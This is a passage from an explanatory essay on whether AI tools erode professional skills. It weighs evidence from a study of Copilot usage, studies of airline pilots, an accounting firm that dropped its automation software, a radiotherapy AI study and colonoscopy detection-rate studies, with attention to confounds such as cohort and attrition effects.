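gap now = gap before AI + (change among heavy users − change among light users)

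For the first bank this gives −8 = −7 + (−1), and for the second 0 = 8 + (−8). A single test measures only the left-hand side, the present gap between the groups. Any gap could reflect a large loss, no loss or even a gain, depending on where the two groups started. Testing more people doesn't help, because it only measures that gap more precisely.

Random assignment would make the groups alike at the start, apart from chance differences. Single-session experiments use random assignment, but they end long before anyone could lose a skill.

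### Later users and people who leave

Comparing people by how long they have used AI has a similar problem. Suppose some analysts at a bank have used an assistant for four years and others for one. The first group may have asked for it out of curiosity, while the second group started when their manager made it compulsory. Any difference in skill could come from the extra three years of use or from traits that make people volunteer early. This is a cohort problem, meaning that groups who started at different times also differ in other ways.

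Age can cause the same confusion. Gerlich's youngest participants, aged 17 to 25, used AI most and had the lowest critical thinking scores. Their scores could be low without any loss of skill, because people that age may always have rated themselves lower on such questions, or because these participants may never have developed the skill (never-skilling).

A comparison made at one moment also misses people who have already left. Lee and colleagues recruited weekly users of AI, which excluded anyone who had tried it, disliked what it did to their work and stopped. At a workplace, people who struggle may resign or move to another job. Suppose that 100 analysts average 75 points before an assistant arrives, and that each then loses 5 points. The 20 weakest, who had averaged 60, leave. The remaining 80 had averaged 78.75 and now average 73.75, so the group's average has fallen by only 1.25 points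 although every analyst lost 5. If instead everyone had kept their skill and the 20 strongest, who averaged 90, had left for better jobs, the average would have fallen by 3.75 points.

Tracking individuals avoids the mistake in this example, since each of the 80 who stayed would show a loss of 5 points. Tracking can still mislead, because those who left may have changed by more or less than those who stayed. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, point out that longitudinal models do not automatically separate ageing, differences between cohorts and the gains people make from retaking a test. In simulations they cite, ignoring cohort differences made retesting appear to have an effect when it had none.

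### What happened to 12,000 Copilot users

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) is the clearest demonstration of these problems with AI. Hicke and Tomlinson analysed conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. They excluded anyone who had used it in the previous three months, so most of the remaining users were probably new. They then sampled 11,905 people, from those active on a single day to those active on 50 or more, and collected all their conversations from those six months. For comparison, they took about 1,000 random conversations from each day to show what users as a whole were doing.

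Across all users, simple factual look-ups fell from 62.4% of tasks in the first ten days to 49.2% in the last ten. More complex information gathering rose from 12.7% to 19.2%, and text generation from 6.1% to 11.6%. These shifts could mean that people were learning to do more with the chatbot.

Comparing heavy and light users gives a similar result. People who were active on at least 26 days wrote longer sentences than those active on ten or fewer, and used the chatbot more for programming and professional writing. They also completed more of their tasks. When they asked for a summary, for example, their completion rate was about 19 percentage points higher. A researcher with only this comparison might well conclude that practice explained the differences.

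Hicke and Tomlinson had each person's history, so they could compare the first quarter of each user's active days with the last. Individuals had barely changed. Their messages became 6–10% more complex, measured by sentence length, and covered 10–30% fewer different purposes and subjects. Their completion rate rose by 0–2%. Changes in the whole population were about three times as large as changes within individuals, and differences between heavy and light users were about ten times as large.

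Most of the change in the population came from new users. Among people who used Copilot on only one to four days, those who first appeared later in the period already behaved differently from those who had appeared earlier. Their arrival moved the average, while existing users mostly behaved as before. Conversations grew longer across the population, for example, even though they became shorter over time among moderately active users.

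Heavy users also differed from light users in their earliest conversations, before they had much practice. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that differences between users seem "more inherent than learned". Treating the gap between heavy and light users as the effect of practice would have overstated that effect roughly tenfold, about as much as at the first invented bank.

The study measured usage, not skill. A person's sentence length doesn't show whether she could do the task without Copilot, so her ability could have fallen while her habits stayed the same. Some measures are also rough. Another language model judged whether each task was complete, and two human annotators agreed on only 62% of a sample. The study therefore treats completion mainly as a sign of how concrete the user's request was. Averages can also hide individuals who change in opposite directions, and six months with a consumer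 chatbot in 2024 is short compared with years of professional work.

Hicke and Tomlinson repeated the analysis on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Changes within individuals were again mostly smaller than changes in the population. But heavy and light users differed much less, possibly because the data identify people only by IP address, which several people may share and one person may change. The tenfold ratio therefore describes Copilot in 2024 and does not show how far off a skill comparison would be.

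### What the pilot studies establish

Researchers often cite studies of pilots as evidence of deskilling. These studies improve on the surveys by requiring pilots to fly, but many of them also tested each pilot only once.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 volunteers in a Boeing 747 simulator. All were working airline pilots, and they averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. The researchers switched off various systems and scored how well the pilots kept to their assigned course, speed and altitude. They also had the pilots navigate without the flight computer, and secretly disabled the warnings for failing instruments.

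The pilots' hand-eye skills were mostly intact, although only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with all the automation off. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of tracking their position, choosing the next navigational step and recognising failures. They strayed more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude in five of 32 cases while navigating without the computer, by an average of 4,686 feet. Pilots whose minds wandered more when the automation was on also tended to do worse on these mental tasks.

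Werfelman (2015), reporting the study for the aviation industry, wrote that extensive automation "causes pilots to lose proficiency" in some cognitive skills. The study cannot show whether this is true, because it had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group who had flown without automation. All 16 recalled considerable training in the older method of navigation, but their recollections don't measure how well they once performed. Some of the mental tasks may always have been harder than holding a course. The link with mind-wandering has the same weakness as the surveys, since less attentive pilots may both daydream more and navigate worse for reasons unrelated to automation.

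Casner and colleagues compare their results with a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer that did test the same people twice. Those researchers trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots kept their well-learned hand-eye skills, but skills such as recalling procedures and doing mental calculations had deteriorated significantly. This is evidence of loss, but like other research on skill retention, it concerns people who had stopped practising, not pilots who still fly with an autopilot.

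*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) reports a test in which 126 airline pilots flew an approach to landing by hand, using only basic instrument readings. The researchers compared captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less accurately. Fleet predicted accuracy better than any other factor, and recent practice predicted it better than total flying experience or time since flight school.

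The researchers selected these pilots at random, which makes them more representative of their fleets. But nobody assigned pilots to fleets at random, so long-haul pilots may differ in age, in the aircraft they fly or in why they wanted the job. The comparison also reflects practice more than automation, because pilots in both fleets use automation extensively and the long-haul pilots have fewer chances to land. *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), an earlier study, also compared pilots with contrasting levels of practice, 57 in total.

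In 2010, Ebbatson and colleagues reported a similar pattern in airline pilots, whose manual handling in a simulator was related to their recent flying experience, according to Gan and Gan's *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026). Gan and Gan conclude that none of the aviation studies, including this one, isolates the crucial link between a change in someone's practice and how well they later perform alone.

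Together, the studies establish that recent practice predicts manual flying skill, which is more informative than a gap between heavy and light users of a tool. If pilots differed only in lifelong talent, recent flying would probably not predict skill better than thousands of earlier hours, unless the less talented pilots also happened to fly less. Loss through disuse is the more plausible explanation, given the 1971 experiment and the research on skill retention described earlier. How much automation contributes is less certain, because a pilot who monitors it closely may still get useful practice.

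If the same pattern holds for analysts' mental work, the number of ownership chains the bank analyst has traced by hand in the past few months should predict her unaided performance better than her years in the job. Pilots log their hours, but the bank would have to start recording which files she worked through without the assistant.

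## An accounting firm and a radiotherapy clinic studied from the inside

In 2015 a Finnish accounting firm stopped using a program that had handled one of its hardest tasks for years, and its accountants then struggled to do the task themselves. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) reconstructed the case, mainly from interviews, in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*. It is probably the closest published parallel to an analyst who has worked with a cognitive tool for most of a decade. Like the bank analyst, the accountants had to interpret rules, apply them to a client's records and take responsibility for the result.

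### What the software did

The task was fixed asset management, which means keeping accounting records for things a company owns for years, such as machines and buildings. These lose value over time, and a company's accounts and its tax return can write off that loss at different speeds. Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000. Its accounts write off €10,000 a year, while its tax return deducts 25% of the remaining value, which is €25,000 in the first year and €18,750 in the second. After two years the two records differ by €23,750, and an accountant has to keep track of that difference. An energy company owns many such assets. The rules also change often, and there is little official guidance on filling in the forms, so accountants learned the details by doing the work.

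From 2008, a program the researchers call FAMSyst did almost all of this. The accountants entered purchase prices and chose depreciation methods. It calculated the figures, allocated the differences and produced a report laid out like the tax form. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. Its maker updated it when the law changed, and users could press F1 to see how the program had handled an item.

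By this account, the firm used FAMSyst for seven years. An earlier paper on the same firm, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), reports over a decade of use, starting in 2005. The seven-year figure seems more reliable because it follows further interviews and ties the start to the arrival of a new accounting system in 2008.

The firm's managers dropped the program because they wanted fewer separate IT systems, not because it had failed. They moved all accounting to one central system, which had no functions for this task, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets.

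### What the accountants could no longer do

Some months after the change, clients and the tax office began asking about balance sheets that did not match. Nobody had allocated the depreciation differences for two years, according to the 2018 paper by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues. The accountants had sent in requests for the new system, but they could not ask for this function because they didn't know the old program had performed it. One of them remembered hearing that the firm had decided to leave out a "luxury feature", which turned out to be the allocation.

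The accountants also struggled to calculate and report depreciation in complex cases. When the head of the accounting centre asked one of them where certain numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant answered that they came from FAMSyst's report. The firm had to hire the program's maker to trace the errors. It could not ask its own specialist, the one accountant responsible for keeping the others' knowledge up to date, because that person had disliked the decision to drop FAMSyst and left soon afterwards.

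The accountants relearned the task by studying tax law, solving example cases together and taking newly compulsory courses. They also worked out the old program's logic from client records still stored in it. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, their skills were clearly improving. People who had just stopped concentrating would have recovered much faster.

Even so, only part of the problem was deskilling in the strict sense of losing a skill one once had. The researchers held 25 interviews with 16 people between 2016 and 2020, but by their own count only four had experienced skill erosion first-hand. They also use "skill erosion" to include skills that never developed. One of the affected accountants, whom they call Amy, makes the same remarks as "Accountant 2" in the 2018 paper, who had never done the task before the software arrived, so she is a case of never-skilling. Another,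 Mary, joined the department around the time the software arrived. The evidence of lost skills therefore comes mainly from Sue, who had been at the firm for 15 years, and John, the team leader.

The accountants' difficulties after 2015 reflect other changes as well as forgetting. Tax law had changed since 2008, the specialist had left, and the accountants had more manual work. Before FAMSyst, they had also had their own software module for the task, though it left them much to do by hand.

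### How reliance wore away the skill

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues summarise the case in a causal loop diagram. A plus sign on an arrow means two things rise and fall together, and a minus sign means they move in opposite directions. In a loop with an odd number of minus signs, called a balancing loop, a change sets off effects that counteract it. In a loop with an even number, called a reinforcing loop, the effects amplify the change.

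| Loop | Path | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Mindfulness | burden of the task → (+) attention to the task → (+) skill → (−) burden | Balancing |
| Reliance | burden → (+) reliance on software → (−) burden | Balancing |
| Individual skill erosion | reliance → (+) worker's complacency → (−) attention → (+) skill → (−) burden → (+) reliance | Reinforcing |
| Organisational skill erosion | reliance → (+) firm's performance → (+) managers' complacency → (−) enforcement of training → (+) attention → (+) skill → (−) burden → (+) reliance | Reinforcing |

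The two balancing loops are alternative ways of making a hard task easier. An accountant can get better at the task, which takes years, or hand it to the software, which helps at once. The researchers took this structure from a template in management theory called "shifting the burden". The usual example is a tired person who drinks coffee, feels more awake, and so feels less need to sleep better.

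At the firm, complacency weakened attention to the task in three ways. The accountants lost awareness of what they were doing. Sue said she could relax because she didn't have to check whether she was doing the work correctly, and she and her colleagues rarely used the F1 explanations. They also stopped keeping up their competence. Amy often tuned out during internal training, since the program already contained whatever the trainer was explaining. Finally, they stopped checking the output. When the tax office asked questions, Mary pasted in the program's suggested reply, although the accountants were legally responsible for the reports.

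The interviews only partly support the idea that deskilling and reliance reinforce each other. They give much stronger evidence that reliance erodes skill than that lost skill increases reliance. In the diagram, less skilled workers find the task more burdensome and so rely more on the software. But while FAMSyst did the work, the accountants felt little burden and had little left to hand over. Their lack of skill visibly increased their demand for automation only after 2015, when they pleaded for the new system to take over the task.

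Some of the later questions were also leading. For the last round of interviews, the researchers planned to ask why FAMSyst had "caused a decrease" in the accountants' ability to handle complex cases. They also showed the diagram to four people at two other accounting companies, who found it convincing, but this did not test whether the arrows were right.

### Why neither workers nor managers noticed

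FAMSyst almost never made a mistake. The tax office and the auditors had no complaints about its reports, and the tax office asked fewer questions than before. An accountant who skipped a check suffered no consequences and learned nothing about her own ability. The case is evidence of complacency and missing skill, but neither paper describes an accountant letting through a wrong figure from the program, so it can't show how often these accountants would have accepted wrong output.

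The managers saw faster work and correct reports. They had given some thought to expertise, so they had appointed the specialist to attend outside courses and train the others. But they only encouraged the others to attend those courses, and nobody assessed their skills. With results this good, the managers had no obvious business case for more training. Penttinen, one of the researchers, told Athow (2025) in *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating...* that the system was in a way "too perfect".

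In *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?*, Rinta-Kahila reports that the accounting manager still thinks the software was highly beneficial and that complacency simply caught the team off guard. The manager had told the researchers earlier that margins in outsourced accounting were so thin that "automation is the way to go", though he also saw the return to manual work as a chance to rebuild know-how. The head of the centre put more weight on expertise, and managers turned down the accountants' request because they felt that people, not an IT system, should have these capabilities. The firm later tried to automate the repetitive parts again while continuing the training.

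The manager's view is reasonable. The firm saved time for seven years, then paid for consultants and went through a painful period of relearning. Neither paper gives the costs, so we can't tell whether they outweighed the savings. The firm could probably have kept most of the savings and avoided much of the trouble by having each accountant do a few cases by hand every year.

### Fixed rules and generative AI

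FAMSyst followed fixed rules and used no machine learning, so the case applies only partly to generative AI. Such a program gives the same answer to the same input. Once the rules were right, the accountants had little need to catch errors and no practice at it. A language model's mistakes are less predictable, so its users have more reason to keep checking, and stopping does more harm. This difference shrinks as models improve. An assistant that is wrong in one file out of 200 may make an analyst complacent, much as FAMSyst did with the accountants.

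Relearning would probably be harder after years with a language model. The program followed definite rules, so the accountants could recover them from its old records. A model's explanation of an answer may not describe how the model reached it, so an analyst who studied old outputs might learn a plausible method that the model never used.

Generative tools can also change while people are using them. Ruissalo, another of the researchers, told Athow that a prompt may give accurate output for a long time and then stop because the supplier has replaced the model. FAMSyst's maker, by contrast, told users about each legal update and the reasons for it. The accountants faced one abrupt change, on a date their managers had chosen, but an analyst may face several without being told.

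### The first year of AI in a radiotherapy department

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) introduced the phrase "intuition rust" in a study of people who plan radiation treatment for cancer. A treatment plan has to deliver enough radiation to the tumour while sparing the healthy tissue around it. Dosimetrists design the plans, working with doctors and medical physicists. At a North American hospital system with five sites, a commercial AI tool began to propose a first plan, which staff could adjust.

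The researchers followed the tool's first 12 months of routine use. The 42 participants were 15 doctors, 12 physicists, seven dosimetrists and eight administrators. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and in 52 sessions they watched staff work and asked them to think aloud. Planning became 15% faster, and the plans became slightly better.

In the most concrete change observed, a dosimetrist who had normally made three or four candidate plans by hand often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's plan. She said she might be skipping some of her usual tinkering. No errors occurred and the quality of the plans stayed acceptable. She was practising less and could in time lose some skill, but stopping earlier could also be a sensible use of a good tool.

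The rest of the evidence is mostly self-reported. A senior doctor said "My intuition is rusting", explaining that he now sensed less often when something was wrong with a complex plan. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand. During a workshop, the researchers asked "a couple of dosimetrists" to make a plan from scratch without the AI. They succeeded, but took longer than they used to. The researchers give no times for the exercise and had no earlier timings for comparison, so their heading for these findings, "Demonstrable deskilling", is too strong.

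The study lasted a year, but each interviewee apparently gave only one interview, since the list of participants marks 24 people as interviewed and there were 24 interviews. The people interviewed in the last months were different from those interviewed in the first. Some participants also attended workshops or were observed at work, but the published results don't track any individual's speed or accuracy over time.

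When staff voiced concerns partway through the study, the researchers added a feature that showed how colleagues had handled similar cases and why. It was in use by the third workshop, in month six. Staff said it sharpened their manual skills and helped them resist following the AI blindly. When the dosimetrists reported a decline in month nine, they therefore already had this countermeasure. The decline might have been worse without it, but the study had no comparison group to test this.

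Staff still did some checking. One doctor said that in one month his team had caught 23 dose-limit violations that the AI had missed. Nobody counted the violations that both the AI and the team missed. The same team used its records of such catches to prevent a staff cut, which shows that clinicians had a stake in what they told the researchers. People who fear for their jobs have reason to stress that their expertise is both essential and under threat, though they may still be right.

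Mitchell and colleagues, in their position paper on AI agents, cite "intuition rust" and the measured decline in colonoscopy as documented negative effects of sustained AI use. Samir Passi, a coauthor of that paper, also worked on the radiotherapy study. The colonoscopy finding is stronger evidence because researchers measured doctors' performance without AI, whereas "intuition rust" is how one doctor described his own experience.

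Other radiotherapy staff did not feel that AI had taken over their expertise. King's College London's *Cancer clinicians welcome AI that supports human expertise* (2026) describes interviews with 32 professionals at five cancer centres in England, who used AI to outline healthy organs on scans. Outlining the organs by hand took between half an hour and two hours per patient, while the AI produced a draft in five or ten minutes for them to correct. They were reminded that their judgement was still necessary because the AI made basic mistakes.

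This is compatible with the American study, because outlining organs is more routine than designing a treatment. One of the English doctors said their expertise did not lie in drawing outlines, and people may not report losing a skill they never valued. These interviewers did not test anyone's skills either. Still, the contrast with the accounting firm is suggestive. The English staff saw the AI make mistakes and kept correcting it, while the accountants saw almost none and stopped looking for them. If that pattern is general, people are most likely to lose their checking skills when they use the tools that seem most reliable.

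### What interviews can establish

Interviews can show the order of events and why people acted as they did. Sue's explanation of why she stopped checking would not appear in any record of her output. Unlike the radiotherapy study, the accounting case also includes events that don't depend on anyone's memory of how skilled they used to be, namely the mismatched balance sheets and the hiring of consultants.

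Interviews can also uncover gaps that a test would miss. If a researcher in 2014 had asked the accountants to list the steps of their job and then tested them on each one, they might have passed, because they would not have listed the allocation of depreciation differences.

But people can report only what they have noticed. Amy said she had felt "no worries whatsoever" while the firm used FAMSyst, so interviews in 2012 would probably have found nothing wrong. The radiotherapy staff voiced concern within months. They may have been losing skill faster, been more reflective, or heard more about deskilling by then, including from the researchers. Interviews alone can't show which explanation is right.

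Neither study tested people before the tool arrived or followed a comparable group that did not use it, so neither can show how much skill anyone lost, how fast, or how much of the change was due to the software. Nor do they measure how common skill loss is, since four affected people at one firm show only that it can happen. The researchers were not looking for skill loss when they came across the accounting case during a broader study of automation. But it became a case study because things went wrong, and a firm that dropped similar software without trouble would have attracted less interest.

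Rinta-Kahila and colleagues proposed in 2018 to compare similar organisations that had all used the same software, some of which had since stopped. That would supply a comparison group, but still no measurement from before the software arrived. The hospital could easily have obtained one by giving its dosimetrists a few old cases to plan by hand before the AI was switched on, recording the time and quality, and setting equally difficult cases a year later.

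## Colonoscopy with AI: a three-month decline in Poland and a three-year study in Japan

Many clinics record how often their endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, find what they are looking for, and these records go back to before the clinics used AI. The accountants and the radiotherapy staff had no such records. Two research teams have used the clinics' records to study whether doctors get worse at working without AI. The team in Poland found a decline within about three months, while the team in Japan found none in three years.

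In a colonoscopy, the doctor guides a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly pulling the tube back. The doctor is looking for polyps, which are growths on the lining, and especially for adenomas, the polyps that can turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection software analyses the video live and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. It can only flag what the doctor brings into view.

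The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Finding five adenomas in a patient counts the same as finding one. The rate matters because patients whose doctors have high rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

Nobody knows how many adenomas a doctor overlooked, however, so the detection rate can fall because the doctor misses more or because the patients have fewer. Budzyń's team in Poland found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but in only 14.8% of younger ones. Likewise, if the bank analyst reports fewer sanctioned owners this year, she may be missing more of them, or fewer of the bank's customers may have them.

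### What happened at four Polish centres

The Polish study is the most cited evidence that AI erodes a professional skill. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined records from four centres that began using AI as part of a randomised trial between 25 November and 14 December 2021. From then on, the processor switched on automatically for some days and off for others, so whether a patient's examination included AI depended on its date.

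The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from about three months before the centres introduced it and about three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to allow time for doctors to get used to the software. All the examinations were diagnostic, done for reasons such as symptoms or earlier polyps rather than for routine screening.

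The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. In colonoscopies performed without AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the software was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients. Adjusted for the patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times the earlier odds (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

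Throughout the second period, the same doctors alternated between days with AI and days without it. Nobody withdrew the AI, though people often say the doctors used it for three months and then had to work without it. The researchers' reply to their critics encourages that version by describing a decline "once AI was withdrawn".

The doctors still had plenty of unaided practice after AI was introduced, doing 648 of the 1,382 counted examinations without it. They used AI in the other 734, about 39 per doctor. They also used it in some early examinations excluded from the count, and probably in screening, but their total exposure was still small compared with the more than 2,000 colonoscopies each had done in their career.

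### Rival explanations for the Polish drop

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that three months is a short time in which to lose a skill, and asked whether the doctors had changed their habits instead. The research on skill retention described earlier supports his doubt, because it implies that people lose only a little skill after three months without any practice, and these doctors had not stopped practising.

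Budzyń and colleagues argue that the drop was not just a change over time, because such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in skill over a short period. But that is also a reason to doubt that AI changed their skill. They propose that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when it is off, which would be a drop in attention rather than deskilling in the strict sense. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was on.

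On 1 January 2022, shortly after the centres introduced the AI, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme for the year. The centres used the freed capacity to examine more people from the waiting list, and diagnostic examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Osmani suggested that the heavier workload could have tired or hurried the doctors. But these figures exclude screening examinations, so they don't establish that the workload grew. If diagnostic patients took the places of screening patients, the doctors may have been no busier than before.

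*Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, an analysis of 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal, gives another reason to doubt it. Without AI, doctors found adenomas in 39.4% of their first three patients of the day and in 40.9% of their fourth to seventh. With AI, the rate fell from 49.9% in the first group to 39.9% in the second. The software therefore seemed to help less later in the day, while unaided detection did not decline, though doctors seeing later patients are not necessarily rushed.

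Rushed examinations remain a possible explanation for the decline, since doctors who spend less time looking usually find less. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the Polish researchers had no record of withdrawal time, the time doctors spent inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back.

A change in the patients is harder to rule out. The second group was slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, which would lower the detection rate, but it also included more men, which would raise it. These differences cannot explain much of the decline, because age alone would produce a drop of 6 points only if the share of patients aged 60 or over fell by about 29 points, and adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result. But the researchers could adjust only for what they had recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for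 37% of patients. People who had been on a waiting list may well have had fewer adenomas than those the centres had already examined in the autumn. Budzyń and colleagues accept that the suspension of screening may have distorted their comparison.

The doctors found advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, at almost the same rate before AI (0.062 per colonoscopy) and afterwards (0.063). They found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second. If the later patients had been healthier, one would expect fewer growths of every kind, whereas a less watchful doctor might miss small adenomas but still see large ones. This result therefore slightly favours a change in the doctors over a change in the patients.

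However, the numbers are too small to be strong evidence. If advanced adenomas had fallen by about a fifth, as the overall detection rate did, their average would have dropped by only 0.013. The study's confidence interval runs from a drop of about 0.03 to a rise of about 0.03, so the result is consistent with both that decline and no change.

Detection rates fell most at the centres that had found the most adenomas, as the following table shows. The later rates are calculated from the totals that Budzyń and colleagues published for each centre.

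| Centre | Before AI | After AI arrived, on days without it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 |

The researchers suggest that centres with low rates may have had less room to get worse, or that the pattern may be regression to the mean. An unusually high score is usually partly due to luck, so the next score tends to be closer to average. Regression to the mean could explain why Centre 3 fell further than Centre 2. It does not explain the fall in the average as easily, because low scores should then have risen, and none of the four centres improved.

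The doctors show a similar pattern. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women in the study and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men. The five women, who started with much higher rates, therefore account for about two thirds of the missing detections. Their sex is probably irrelevant. The finding depends heavily on what happened to a few doctors, and the study had too few examinations per doctor to determine what did.

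After doctors started using AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on days when it was on. This was 2.9 percentage points more than on days when it was off, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but 3.1 points less than before they had AI. In randomised trials, AI has typically raised the rate by about 8 points.

The rate fell on both kinds of day. This could have happened because the later patients had fewer adenomas, or because the doctors had got worse and the software made up for only half of the loss. Budzyń and colleagues favour the second explanation. They also suggest that AI may have looked good in earlier trials partly because the doctors in the comparison groups had already become worse at working without it. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking, trial by trial, whether those doctors had used AI. She also notes that it is unclear whether all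 the Polish patients examined without AI in the second period were randomly assigned to that group.

### Letters about what the doctors had lost

Doctors may lose some of one skill because they are developing another. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, call this skill reallocation. They argue that if software reliably detects polyps, doctors may spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the lining or deciding which growths matter. They write that the Polish study shows this already happening.

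The study does not show this. It did not measure anything the doctors might have started doing better, and results that might have improved as a consequence, such as the number of advanced adenomas, stayed flat. The distinction is still useful for analysts. If the bank analyst reads fewer registers but questions more of the assistant's conclusions, a test of register reading alone would show only the loss. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately and to schedule regular practice with the software off.

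Another letter, by Levartovsky and Kopylov, concerns sessile serrated lesions, a different type of growth that can also lead to cancer. Budzyń and colleagues had left them out of the detection rate so that it would match the rate used in older research. In their reply, they accept that the decline might be larger with these lesions included, because spotting them takes more mental effort, but nobody has tested this. They also describe the study more cautiously than most accounts do, calling it "hypothesis-generating" and saying that the field now needs to determine whether the effect is genuine.

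### Three years in one Japanese hospital

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers colonoscopies performed from January 2021 to December 2023. The hospital had installed AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the two kinds of room, so the doctors worked both with and without AI, much as in Poland. The researchers excluded examinations by beginners, emergencies and patients with known polyps, among others. They matched patients examined with AI to similar patients examined without it, which left 2,356 in each group.

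The researchers in Japan divided the doctors into high detectors, who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived, and low detectors, who had found them in fewer. In examinations without AI, the high detectors improved over the three years and the low detectors did not change significantly.

To follow the doctors over time, the researchers used cumulative-sum analysis, which keeps a running total of how far results are above or below a target. In a simple version with a target of 25%, a doctor gains 0.75 points for each patient in whom she finds an adenoma and loses 0.25 for each patient in whom she finds none. Her total stays roughly level if she finds adenomas in 25% of patients, rises by 5 points per 100 patients if she finds them in 30%, and falls by 5 if she finds them in 20%.

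The advantage is that a change shows up as a bend in the line. Suppose a doctor finds adenomas in 30% of her first 200 patients and in 20% of the patients after that. Her overall average stays above 25% until the 400th patient, but her line starts to fall soon after the 200th. The bank could draw the same line for an analyst if someone eventually learned which of her files contained a problem.

The line has weaknesses too. A change in the patients moves it the same way as a change in the doctor. And if a doctor's ability drops at the start and then holds steady, the line shows the drop only if the target is her rate from before the AI.

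Three years is long enough for doctors to improve for reasons unrelated to AI, such as experience, training or better cameras. A large enough improvement could hide a loss of skill caused by AI. No group of doctors at the hospital worked without AI throughout, so the researchers could not measure how much the doctors would have improved without it.

The doctors may also have been accustomed to AI before the study began. Kudo works at Showa University Northern Yokohama Hospital. *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy Practice in Japan* (Misawa, Kudo and Mori, 2024) describes how the hospital's researchers obtained approval for an AI system called EndoBRAIN. The same three published their first experience with AI polyp detection in 2018. If some doctors in the study had already worked with such software, it may already have affected them when the "before" records were made.

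The accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), describes the study as the first robust evidence that long-term AI use does not deskill endoscopists. It also notes that the study covers a single centre and that the study's authors include developers of the AI system. Doctors at a hospital that builds its own detection software are probably unusually interested in detection, and they may learn more from the boxes on the screen than doctors elsewhere would.

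### A dispute over missed cancers

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, drew a more worrying conclusion from the Japanese data. The rate of high-grade adenomas, whose cells already look close to cancerous, was 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it, and the rate of invasive cancers was 1.8% without AI and 0.7% with it. Henry and East suggest that the software draws doctors' attention to trivial polyps and away from dangerous ones. If so, a doctor's adenoma detection rate could rise while her patients become less safe.

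In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's team reports underlying counts of 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it, and 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. With 2,356 patients in each group, 79 adenomas would be 3.4%, not 4.6%. The figures are consistent if the percentages are shares of all growths found, not of patients. In that case, most of the difference in the high-grade adenoma percentages arises because doctors find more harmless growths with AI, which makes the dangerous ones a smaller share of the total.

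The difference in cancers is harder to explain. Okumura's team attributes it to unmeasured differences between the patients, because the cancers averaged about two centimetres across and an experienced doctor would rarely overlook one that size, whether or not the AI drew a box around it. This is plausible, but it weakens the team's main result. If the rooms without AI received patients with more cancers, those patients may also have had more adenomas, which would make unaided detection look better than it was.

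### A Norwegian trial that did take the AI away

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in Norway in which 13 doctors worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. People often imagine that the Polish study had this design. The Norwegian trial ran from November 2021 to June 2025 at three clinics and covered 5,013 colonoscopies. Yuichi Mori coauthored both studies, so their different results do not come from rival research groups.

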